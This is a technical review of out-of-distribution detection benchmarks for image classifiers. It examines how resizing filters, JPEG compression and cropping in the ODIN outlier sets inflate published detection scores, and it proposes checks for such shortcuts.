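JPEG compression can also leave traces, because it divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block only approximately. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at Pillow's default quality of 75, the FID between the JPEGs and the uncompressed versions was about 21, although the two look almost the same. The church photographs in LSUN are also JPEGs of quality 75. A 32-pixel crop from such a photograph keeps the compression marks, while shrinking the photograph by a factor of eight with full averaging reduces each JPEG block to roughly one pixel. Parmar and colleagues recommend the lossless PNG format for new datasets, which would also suit a finished outlier set.

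### How the ODIN sets were made

Liang and colleagues chose the position of each crop at random. Their paper describes the resizing only as "downsampling" and doesn't give the interpolation method, the software, or the size of the source images.

Later researchers disagree about which interpolation method earlier work used to resize images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, write that earlier work, including ODIN, often used linear interpolation. They found that it causes severe aliasing, which makes the outliers easy to detect, so they used a Lanczos filter instead. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, write that researchers typically use nearest-neighbour interpolation. They resized LSUN photographs with four kinds of interpolation and judged the nearest-neighbour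 version most similar to the benchmark's resized LSUN set.

Both accounts could be partly right. With a fixed-width filter, bilinear and nearest-neighbour interpolation produce the same image for some source sizes, and for others bilinear still skips most of the pixels. But linear interpolation doesn't have to cause severe aliasing, because Pillow's version widens the filter.

TinyImageNet's small source images make skipped pixels a less likely cause of noise in the resized set. If Liang and colleagues started from the 64-pixel files and used plain bilinear interpolation with centred sample points, each output pixel was the average of all four pixels in its block, so no pixels were skipped. Strong noise would then need another cause. They may have used nearest-neighbour interpolation or different sample points, or started from larger ImageNet originals. The aliasing could also have already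 been in the 64-pixel files, which are reduced versions of ImageNet photographs.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) used ODIN's outlier sets and also describes their crops as 32 pixels square. Neither paper mentions a border, but anyone who downloads the files should check their dimensions and their outermost rows and columns. A black frame one pixel wide would cover 124 of the 1,024 pixels and mark every image as an outlier. Files that aren't 32 pixels square would need another crop or resize before the network could use them.

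### Which sets lie closer to CIFAR-100

Liang and colleagues calculated the maximum mean discrepancy for the full CIFAR-100 as well as for CIFAR-80. The calculation starts with a similarity $k$ between two images, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixel values move apart. For image sets $V$ and $W$,

$$
\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(v, v')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w, w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(v, w)]
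$$

where $v, v'$ are two random images from $V$ and $w, w'$ two from $W$.

The distances from CIFAR-100 were nearly the same as those from CIFAR-80, about 0.4 for the crops and 0.1 for the resized sets. The crops were also much further away when measured by energy distance. Liang and colleagues suggest that crops contain only local context, whereas resized images keep global patterns like those in CIFAR-100.

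That explanation is plausible, but the resized sets could be this close even if resizing had left a trace. Fine noise barely changes a distance computed over whole images. If pixel values vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the squared difference between two unrelated photographs averages 0.125 per pixel value. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to one of them raises this by 0.0025, or 2%. A test that compares neighbouring pixels could easily detect the same noise.

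### Which sets are easier to detect

Crops are farther from the known images than resized images are, but they are not always easier to reject. The table gives the AUROC of Liang and colleagues' DenseNets.

| Known data | Source of unknowns | Softmax, crops | Softmax, resized | ODIN, crops | ODIN, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.830 | 0.704 | 0.971 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.837 | 0.706 | 0.968 | 0.915 |
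| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.992 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, cropped outlier images are easier to detect than resized ones, by about 13 points with the softmax score and 5 or 6 with ODIN. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the gap shrinks to about one point on TinyImageNet, and on LSUN the resized images are slightly easier to detect.

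The reversal on LSUN is small and doesn't hold for every network. With Liang and colleagues' other two networks, ODIN's AUROC on the same images is higher for the crops than for the resized images, by 0.5 and 8.1 points. DeVries and Taylor trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-10 using a slightly different procedure, and the networks' average softmax AUROC was 0.948 for LSUN crops and 0.946 for resized LSUN.

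The evidence that crops can be harder to detect is much stronger when SVHN is the known data. DeVries and Taylor's DenseNets had an average softmax AUROC of 0.937 on LSUN crops and 0.986 on resized LSUN images, with an FPR95 of 28.3% on the crops and 6.0% on the resized images. Crops were also harder for two other kinds of network, and TinyImageNet crops were harder than resized TinyImageNet images by about a point. This may be because SVHN images are themselves close-up crops of larger photographs, often with plain surfaces around the digits, so a crop of a wall resembles them more than a picture of a whole room does.

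Tuning can also decide which set looks easier. For the table above, Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each outlier set. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the best pixel shift for LSUN crops was zero on all three networks, while every other outlier set needed some shift. They also tried settings chosen on one set with the images of another:

| Set used to tune ODIN | FPR95, LSUN crops | FPR95, resized LSUN |
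|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet crops | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| LSUN crops | 8.1% | 10.4% |

Both rows use the same DenseNet and source photographs. With settings chosen on TinyImageNet, ODIN accepts almost three times as many crops as resized images, but with settings chosen on LSUN crops, it accepts more resized images than crops. A paper that compares crops with resized images should therefore use the same settings for both, chosen on images from neither set.

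## How much resizing changes published results

If careless shrinking left noise in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images, a short program should be able to detect them without recognising their contents. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) wrote such a program in *CSI* and ran it on the resized sets that Liang and colleagues released for ODIN.

### A detector without a neural network

The program first measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. This quantity is the total variation of an image $x$:

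$$
\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2
$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ contains all pairs of adjacent pixels. The smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the $M$ training images:

$$
s(x) = \left| \text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{TV}(x_m) \right|
$$

A high score means "unknown". A grey 2×2 image has four pairs of adjacent pixels, two horizontal and two vertical. The table shows the score calculation for three such images, assuming that the training images average 0.04.

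| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Total variation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle shading | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.02 | 0.98 |

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the smoothness score had these AUROCs:

| Unknown images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized (ODIN's files) | 0.957 |
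| TinyImageNet, resized (ODIN's files) | 0.905 |
| SVHN | 0.859 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.662 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 0.441 |

On ODIN's two resized sets, the program beats an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Tack and colleagues trained five such classifiers, whose softmax scores averaged 0.907 on LSUN and 0.883 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has new classes but the same kind of image, the program does little better than chance.

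A high smoothness AUROC doesn't prove that resizing caused it. SVHN probably scores 0.859 because its images are unusually smooth. A single-color image gets a score equal to the average total variation of the training images, and a CIFAR-10 image can score higher only if its total variation is more than twice that average.

### The rebuilt sets

Tack and colleagues made the two replacement sets marked FIX. For LSUN (FIX), they drew 1,000 images from each of the ten scene classes in LSUN's training set. For ImageNet (FIX), they drew 10,000 training images from ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet classes. They first removed the airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner classes to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10.

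They resized both with the `Resize` function of torchvision, PyTorch's image library. For Pillow images, this function uses Pillow's widened filter, but for PyTorch tensors it long used a fixed-width one, so anyone repeating the procedure should check which input type they pass.

The next table shows how trained detectors did on the old and new sets. Rot learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, Rot+Trans also predicts shifts, and GOAD is a related method. CSI learns to match altered copies of the same image and to separate them from rotated copies. None of these four methods uses class labels here. The softmax score comes from the ordinary classifiers.

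| Method | LSUN, old | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet, old | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| GOAD | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.833 |
| Rot+Trans | 0.928 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| CSI | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |

The four label-free methods rank in the same order on both pairs of sets, and CSI's lead grows. But the softmax score, which Tack and colleagues list in a separate table, moves from last of the five on the old TinyImageNet set to second on ImageNet (FIX).

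These comparisons don't isolate the effect of resizing, because the rebuilt sets contain different photographs. ImageNet (FIX) draws on 26 classes, compared with 200 in TinyImageNet, and it leaves out known classes, whereas TinyImageNet includes some, such as dogs. Removing known classes should make a set easier, so it can't explain the drop, but the change in subjects might explain part of it.

### The same photographs with four filters

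In a better-controlled experiment, Anirudh and Thiagarajan shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test images with four of Pillow's interpolation methods and tested the same detectors, using ResNet-34 networks, on each version. Pillow widens the filters for the other three methods when it shrinks an image, so only the nearest-neighbour version skips most of the original pixels.

They compared the softmax score with three other methods. The energy score is the logarithm of $\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, where the $f_i(x)$ are the logits. The Gram-matrix method compares the patterns of activity an image produces inside the network with those produced by the training images. AMP makes several predictions for an image, each relative to a different training image, and lowers its confidence when the predictions disagree. The table gives FPR95.

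| Known data | Method | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 69.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
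| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.8% |

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the Gram-matrix method wrongly accepts about 180 of the 10,000 images resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, and about 4,900 when they are resized with bicubic interpolation. It ranks first of the four methods under nearest-neighbour interpolation, third under bilinear, and last under bicubic and Lanczos. The softmax score changes by 4 to 6 points.

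With CIFAR-100 as the known data, every method does much worse on the smoother images. The Gram-matrix method's FPR95 roughly doubles, but the method drops only from first to second place. The energy score drops from third to last under bilinear interpolation.

For each method, the three smoother filters give results within about four points of each other. Each result is reported as one number with no measure of spread, but a 47-point jump is far too large to come from chance differences between training runs.

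AMP ranks first on all six combinations without nearest-neighbour interpolation. Anirudh and Thiagarajan developed AMP themselves, so this result would be more convincing if another group repeated it. Their finding about the Gram-matrix method doesn't depend on AMP.

### Why some methods gain more from the noise

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image, and each filter $a$ produces a map of its responses $F_a(p)$ at every position $p$. A Gram matrix records how strongly two filters respond at the same places:

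$$
G_{ab} = \sum_p F_a(p) \, F_b(p)
$$

*Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the detector scores an image by how far the entries of its Gram matrices deviate from those of the training data. These matrices sum over positions, which discards the image's layout, so they describe its texture more than its objects.

If one filter in the first layer subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, the entry $G_{aa}$ is the sum of the squared differences between horizontal neighbours, which is the horizontal part of the total variation. Early layers often learn filters roughly like this, so a Gram-matrix detector can include a quantity very close to the smoothness score.

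The softmax score uses only the last layer, and training tends to make a network ignore fine detail that doesn't help it choose a label. This can explain at most part of why the noise helps the softmax score less, because the energy score also uses only the last layer, yet its FPR95 with CIFAR-100 rose by 32 points when bilinear interpolation replaced nearest-neighbour.

Wang and colleagues provide a further test, since they shrank their outlier images with a Lanczos filter. Their method, LA-OOD, attaches a one-class SVM to each of several network layers and uses the output that most strongly indicates an outlier. With a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, LA-OOD had an AUROC of 0.974 on textures, compared with 0.877 for the softmax score. On LSUN, it had 0.873, compared with 0.863.

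Using the intermediate layers helped a great deal when the unknown images had an unusual texture, but it helped little or did harm on scenes shrunk without much aliasing. For example, with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.653 on LSUN, compared with 0.756 for the softmax score.

### A benchmark sorted by meaning

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that under the usual benchmarks, a CIFAR-10 classifier must accept a dog from CIFAR-10 but reject a dog from TinyImageNet. Their benchmark, SC-OOD, defines known and unknown images by class. It has versions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and uses bilinear instead of nearest-neighbour interpolation.

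They first moved whole classes to the known side, such as six dog breeds from TinyImageNet. They then went through the remaining images and moved those that showed a known class, such as a dog in a bucket. For CIFAR-10, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet images but only two of the 10,000 LSUN images. For CIFAR-100, they moved 2,502 TinyImageNet images and 2,429 LSUN images. CIFAR-100 has classes such as bed, couch and bridge, and LSUN has photographs of bedrooms, living rooms and bridges.

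These counts cast doubt on some of ODIN's best results. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and this much label overlap, a detector that judges perfectly by class would reach an AUROC of only about 0.875 on TinyImageNet and 0.879 on LSUN. ODIN scored 0.907 and 0.915 on the old resized sets. It must therefore have given many LSUN images of beds and bridges lower scores than CIFAR-100 images, which raised its AUROC on the old benchmark.

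Yang and colleagues also recorded FPR95 at each step as they turned the old CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet benchmark into the new one. They used TinyImageNet's validation images because, unlike the test images, they have class labels. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about sample outliers. UDG is Yang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Test images, nearest | Validation images, nearest | Validation images, bilinear | Bilinear, sorted by class |
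|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5% | 14.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 1.6% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 0.0% | 59.1% | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| UDG | 12.3% | 18.3% | 43.7% | 48.3% |

The third step changes only the interpolation, not the photographs or labels. It raises FPR95 by 36 points for ODIN, 23 for the energy score and 25 for UDG. TinyImageNet images are only 64 pixels wide, so skipping pixels can matter even when an image shrinks by a factor of two. Sorting the images by class adds only 5 to 7 points.

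Between the first two columns, FPR95 rises by 14 points for ODIN and 21 for the energy score. Chance should change it by about a point at most, because the test and validation images show the same 200 classes and each set has 10,000 images. The two sets probably differ in some way besides the choice of photographs. For example, the test images may be ODIN's ready-made files, while Yang and colleagues resized the validation images themselves.

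Yang and colleagues found that MCD overfits the outliers it trains on, so its 59-point rise may also come from having learned the look of one particular set of files.

### Are the moved images really like CIFAR?

Sorting by class raised FPR95 for all four methods but barely changed AUROC, which even rose slightly for ODIN, from 0.883 to 0.888. Yang and colleagues say that CIFAR dogs and ImageNet dogs differ negligibly in appearance. If so, the images they moved should be about as easy to label as CIFAR-10's own.

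Their accuracy figures suggest otherwise. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 95.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 92.54% once the 1,207 TinyImageNet images had joined them. Its accuracy on the new images alone was therefore

$$
\frac{0.9254 \times 11{,}207 - 0.9502 \times 10{,}000}{1{,}207} \approx 72\%
$$

For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 41% on the 2,502 moved images, against 76.65% on CIFAR-100's own images. The moved images may show the object small or partly hidden, or TinyImageNet may look different from CIFAR. In either case, a network is likely to give them lower scores. Because they make up about a tenth of the known images in the CIFAR-10 test, accepting 95% of all known images requires a lower threshold, which also accepts more unknown images. This would explain why FPR95 rose while AUROC hardly changed.

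The new benchmark therefore also tests whether a method can handle images of known classes from another source. This is a reasonable requirement for a classifier in use, but results for CIFAR's own images and for the moved images should appear separately.

### Scores on SC-OOD

The next table gives averages over SC-OOD's six outlier datasets for a ResNet-18. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. Outlier exposure, MCD and UDG all trained on TinyImageNet's training images without their labels. The figures for AMP come from Anirudh and Thiagarajan.

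| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.3% | 0.893 | 81.5% | 0.782 |
| ODIN | 52.0% | 0.820 | 81.9% | 0.780 |
| Energy | 50.0% | 0.838 | 81.7% | 0.793 |
| Outlier exposure | 50.5% | 0.889 | 80.1% | 0.785 |
| MCD | 73.0% | 0.839 | 85.1% | 0.748 |
| UDG | 36.2% | 0.938 | 75.5% | 0.796 |
| AMP | 36.8% | 0.924 | 70.3% | 0.822 |

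On CIFAR-10, only UDG and AMP have a higher AUROC than the plain softmax score. On FPR95, the softmax score does worse than every method except MCD. Yang and colleagues give the softmax results in an appendix but leave them out of their main comparison. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score, ODIN, the energy score and outlier exposure are within about two points of each other on both metrics.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) also separates appearance from class, by using an image generator to make two kinds of test image. One kind looks like the known data but has a different meaning, and the other looks different but has a similar meaning. Leading detectors that did very well on the conventional test sets did considerably worse on these images. Generated images avoid the problem of using photographs from other datasets, but they need the same checks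 because the generator can leave its own traces in them.

### What happened to ODIN's gain

ODIN's large gain on resized images from other datasets could have come from what the images show or from artifacts left by resizing. The next table compares ODIN's gain on several versions of LSUN, all with CIFAR-100 as the known data.

| Version of LSUN | Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
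| Old resized files, Liang and colleagues | DenseNet | 0.706 | 0.915 | 0.209 |
| Old resized files, Anirudh and Thiagarajan | WideResNet | 0.754 | 0.818 | 0.064 |
| Lanczos, Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 | 0.730 | 0.736 | 0.006 |
| Lanczos, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.019 |
| Bilinear and sorted by class, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.009 |

On the smoother images, ODIN gains at most two points, about the same as on held-out classes. The networks and tuning differ from row to row, and Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from the outlier set itself, so the table can't show how much of the original gain came from resizing. But every row uses LSUN scenes, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 points.

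### Open-set results on the old files

All the evidence above concerns out-of-distribution detectors, measured by AUROC or FPR95. Open-set results on ODIN's images are usually macro-F1 scores, such as those Yoshihashi and colleagues report for CROSR, and none of the experiments above recomputes those scores on rebuilt sets.

A rough conversion shows how large the effect on macro-F1 could be. Suppose a test has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 unknown ones, and the threshold accepts 95% of each known class. Suppose also that the classifier labels every accepted known image correctly and spreads the accepted unknown ones evenly over the ten classes. The FPR95 figures for nearest-neighbour and bicubic interpolation then give these scores:

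| Method | Macro-F1, nearest | Macro-F1, bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 0.966 | 0.767 |
| Softmax | 0.795 | 0.780 |

A method that relies on texture could lose 0.20 in macro-F1 and, as a result, its lead over the baseline. Whether any published open-set method would lose this much depends on what information it uses from the network.

CROSR's results give some reason to think that its gain doesn't come from aliasing. On Yoshihashi and colleagues' plain network, CROSR's lead over OpenMax with ordinary training averaged about 0.06 on the cropped sets and 0.07 on the resized ones. If the lead came mainly from interpolation noise, it should have been much smaller on the crops. But crops can differ from CIFAR-10 in other ways, so this doesn't show that CROSR recognised new classes.

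Researchers kept using the old sets after these warnings. Anirudh and Thiagarajan use them for their main results in the same paper that shows the effect of interpolation. *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares open-set methods on all four cropped and resized sets. The table gives macro-F1 for the paper's method and PROSER, both on a small VGG network.

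| Method | ImageNet-crop | LSUN-crop | ImageNet-resize | LSUN-resize | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSER | 0.849 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.842 | 0.851 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.865 |

Park and colleagues' method leads PROSER on average only because it does better on both resized sets; PROSER does better on both cropped sets. Park and colleagues' method may be better at recognising that a whole scene belongs to no known class, or it may respond more strongly to resizing noise. Running both methods on the same LSUN photographs, shrunk once with nearest-neighbour interpolation and once with a widened filter, would help to tell these explanations apart.

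In that comparison, Park and colleagues copied the softmax baseline's average of 0.645 from Yoshihashi and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.5. When Park and colleagues ran the baseline themselves, on a larger network and with a threshold that rejects 10% of the validation images, it averaged 0.799. Stronger random changes to the training images raised this to 0.872, above the 0.865 of their own method on the small network. Anyone who repeats these tests on rebuilt images should therefore rerun the baselines too.

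## Checking a benchmark for shortcuts

Other confounds can remain in the test even after a builder remakes the outlier images with a better filter. Several checks can find them, and it makes sense to start with the ones that need no trained classifier, since they take the least work.

### Scores that ignore class

The builder starts by scoring every test image with simple measurements that don't involve recognising anything:

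- the smoothness score that Tack and colleagues used on ODIN's resized files
- the average red, green and blue values
- the brightness of the outermost rows and columns
- the size of the image file after compression

The third measurement would have caught the black border on the LSUN crops that many papers test on. *DOS* (2023), a paper on choosing outliers for training, reports removing the border to make the comparison fair.

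Compressed size measures an image's complexity, because a compressor needs more bits for a photo of gravel than for one of a plain wall. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) divides the compressed size in bits by the number of pixel values. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a file of 1,920 bytes uses 5 bits per value. The builder should measure the images as the network receives them, all saved in the same lossless format. Otherwise the sizes may differ only because one source came as JPEGs.

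Serrà and colleagues investigated why generative models, which learn how probable an image is, often fail to detect outliers. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9. They concluded that compressed size alone would detect outliers about as well as the models do. The table gives the AUROC of one of these models, Glow, when a low probability counts as "unknown".

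| Images compared with CIFAR-10's training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 |

The 0.083 for SVHN is also a warning, because reversing the score would give 0.917. SVHN images are so simple that the model assigns them a higher probability than the photographs it trained on. A builder should therefore look for values far from 0.5 in either direction.

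CIFAR-10's test images contain no new classes, yet they score 0.564, probably because the model had trained on the images they were compared with. The known images in a benchmark must be ones the network wasn't trained on.

A high score doesn't prove that the known and unknown images were processed differently, since a class can have its own typical colour or texture. For a baseline, the builder can treat each known class in turn as the unknown one and compute the same scores. If mean colour separates ships from the other known classes with an AUROC of 0.75, then a score of 0.75 on the outlier set could also reflect an ordinary difference between classes. A score well outside the range for the known classes is a reason to suspect the processing.

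A benchmark can still contain shortcuts when scores are near 0.5, because each measurement detects only one kind of difference. A very small network can detect more. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people and networks had to tell which of three web collections a photograph came from. Twenty experts averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Such a small network is unlikely to have recognized the content of the photographs better than the experts did, so it probably used details that people overlook.

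The builder can also run the detection methods on a network with random weights, which has learned no classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested seven methods on five untrained ResNet-50s. The methods tended to rate heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as more "unknown" than the originals, and noisy ones as less "unknown", although neither set contains a new class. On a set of new classes from the same image collection, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. A trained network may respond to other features, so a benchmark can pass this test and still contain a shortcut.

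### Known classes from the outlier source

Next, the builder takes images of known classes from the outlier source and crops or resizes them the same way as the unknown ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary known images should accept about 95% of these too. If it rejects 40% of them, something about the source is causing the extra rejections, and it may also cause many of the correct rejections in the benchmark.

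SC-OOD already identifies the TinyImageNet images that show CIFAR-10 classes. The rate at which a classifier rejects such images can't show whether the cause is the processing or something else about the source, such as the size of the objects. Some sources also have hardly any images of the known classes, as with LSUN when the known classes come from CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues ran a harsher version of this check with ImageNet-OOD. It contains 31,807 unknown images from 637 classes in the larger ImageNet collection. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six removing mislabelled images. For the known images, they used either ordinary ImageNet photographs or altered images of the known classes. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.

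| Known images | Softmax | Largest logit | ViM | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.464 | 0.397 |
| Artworks and other renditions | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.359 | 0.369 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.318 | 0.263 |

ViM gives a sketch of a known class a higher "unknown" score than a photograph of a new class in about 68% of pairs. This result doesn't predict the effect of changing the resizing filter, because a sketch differs from a photograph far more than one resized image differs from another. But it shows that a detector can respond more strongly to the look of an image than to its class.

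### One operation at a time

To find the cause of a difference, the builder changes a single step for the same photographs. Anirudh and Thiagarajan did this with four kinds of interpolation. Three other steps need the same treatment:

- **Crop:** compare the whole image with a central crop. If the network's input size is fixed, a tighter crop also makes the objects larger and reduces the amount of shrinking, so the builder should record both.
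- **Source resolution:** make copies of each large photograph at 1,000, 500 and 250 pixels with an antialiasing filter, then resize them all to the network's input size.
- **JPEG quality:** save copies at qualities of 95, 75 and 50 before shrinking them.

Yang and colleagues give an example of the first. They zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, and the network still recognised it with 98% confidence. The photograph's softmax score stayed above those of 95% of the unknown images, but its ViM score fell from above those of 99% of them to above those of only 62%. A single photograph doesn't show how often such drops happen.

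The best evidence on JPEG quality as a shortcut comes from research on detecting AI-generated images. Some datasets in that field store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images in a lossless format. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that detectors are likely to classify generated images as natural once those images are compressed.

The same difference can distort a test of robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines a detector that relies on image reconstruction and the network AlexNet. Its AUROC seemed to rise by 0.022 when the images were saved at a JPEG quality of 50. When all images were first resaved at quality 95, the rise was only 0.011, and almost all of it came from one generator, BigGAN, whose enlarged low-resolution images react unusually to compression.

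Re-saving the images can't remove the marks of earlier compression, so a benchmark builder can also report results separately for compressed and uncompressed sources, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does. Its method performed about equally well on both.

### Separating class from processing

A detector may reject more unknown images after a change in processing because it has become better at recognising new classes, or because it rejects anything processed that way. To tell these apart, the benchmark's builder applies the old and new processing to both known and unknown images and keeps the detector's threshold fixed.

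| | Known, original | Known, altered | Unknown, original | Unknown, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5% | 35% | 40% | 70% |
| Detector B | 5% | 10% | 55% | 60% |

A benchmark that alters only the unknown images reports only the first and last columns. Detector A then looks better, because it rejects 70% of the unknown images and B rejects only 60%. When the known and unknown images both get the original processing, B rejects 55% of the unknown images and A only 40%.

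Let $r$ be a rejection rate, with $K$ and $U$ for known and unknown images and $O$ and $A$ for original and altered processing. The gap that the mismatched benchmark shows has three parts:

$$
r_{UA} - r_{KO} = \underbrace{(r_{UO} - r_{KO})}_{\text{class}} + \underbrace{(r_{KA} - r_{KO})}_{\text{processing}} + \underbrace{(r_{UA} - r_{UO}) - (r_{KA} - r_{KO})}_{\text{interaction}}
$$

Detector A's 65-point gap consists of 35 points from class and 30 from processing. Detector B's 55-point gap consists of 50 points from class and five from processing. The interaction is zero for each detector because the altered processing adds the same number of points for known and unknown images.

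Suppose a crop raises a detector's rejection rate from 40% to 70% for unknown images, but only from 5% to 8% for known ones. The interaction, which is the difference between these two increases, is 27 points. The crop has made known and unknown classes easier to tell apart, perhaps by removing backgrounds that their images share. Heavy blur might instead raise the rates from 40% to 85% for unknown images and from 5% to 80% for known ones. The interaction is then −30 points, and the gap between the rejection rates shrinks from 35 points to five because the blur hides what distinguished the classes.

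Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Detector A shows no interaction in percentage points, but the altered processing multiplies the odds of rejection by about ten for known images and by 3.5 for unknown ones. A paper should therefore report all four rejection rates. With 1,000 images in each group, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

This test is easiest with large original photographs, because the builder can process them in any way. CIFAR's images come at 32 pixels square, so the builder cannot redo the resizing with another filter. The builder would have to take known classes from another source, which would bring back the differences in framing and object size.

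### Traces of resizing at 224 pixels

Many ImageNet networks take images 224 pixels square, which keep far more detail than CIFAR's. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that resizing can still leave traces at this size. They used three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, whose photographs differ in typical size. They drew 10,000 training and 15,000 test images from each, resized them all to 224 pixels, and trained three networks to classify each image by collection. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

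They then repeated the test with residual images. To make one, they shrank a photograph to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size and took the difference between the result and the original, which contains only what the resizing changed. In another experiment, they tried to weaken the traces of the original resizing by shrinking each photograph to 112 pixels and enlarging it to 224. The table gives the accuracy on each kind of image.

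| Network | Normal images | Residual images | Resized in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 88.46% | 70.91% |
| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 89.37% | 68.36% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 88.87% | 71.64% |

The networks identified the collection more accurately from what resizing had changed than from the photographs. But a residual image still contains some content, because the lost detail follows the outlines of objects. It may also reveal the original size more clearly than a normal image does. A photograph smaller than 224 pixels loses little when it is enlarged and shrunk back, so its residual is nearly blank. The result shows that the residual is enough to identify a collection, but not how much the networks rely on that information in normal photographs. The two-step test has a similar weakness, because shrinking to 112 pixels also destroys real detail.

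Another experiment avoids both problems. Saleknia and Sabokrou showed 1,000 computer-made textures, which contain no objects, to the networks trained on normal images. When the textures were 100 pixels square, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, which is more typical of CC, they assigned 493 to 571 to CC. The original size must therefore have influenced the answer.

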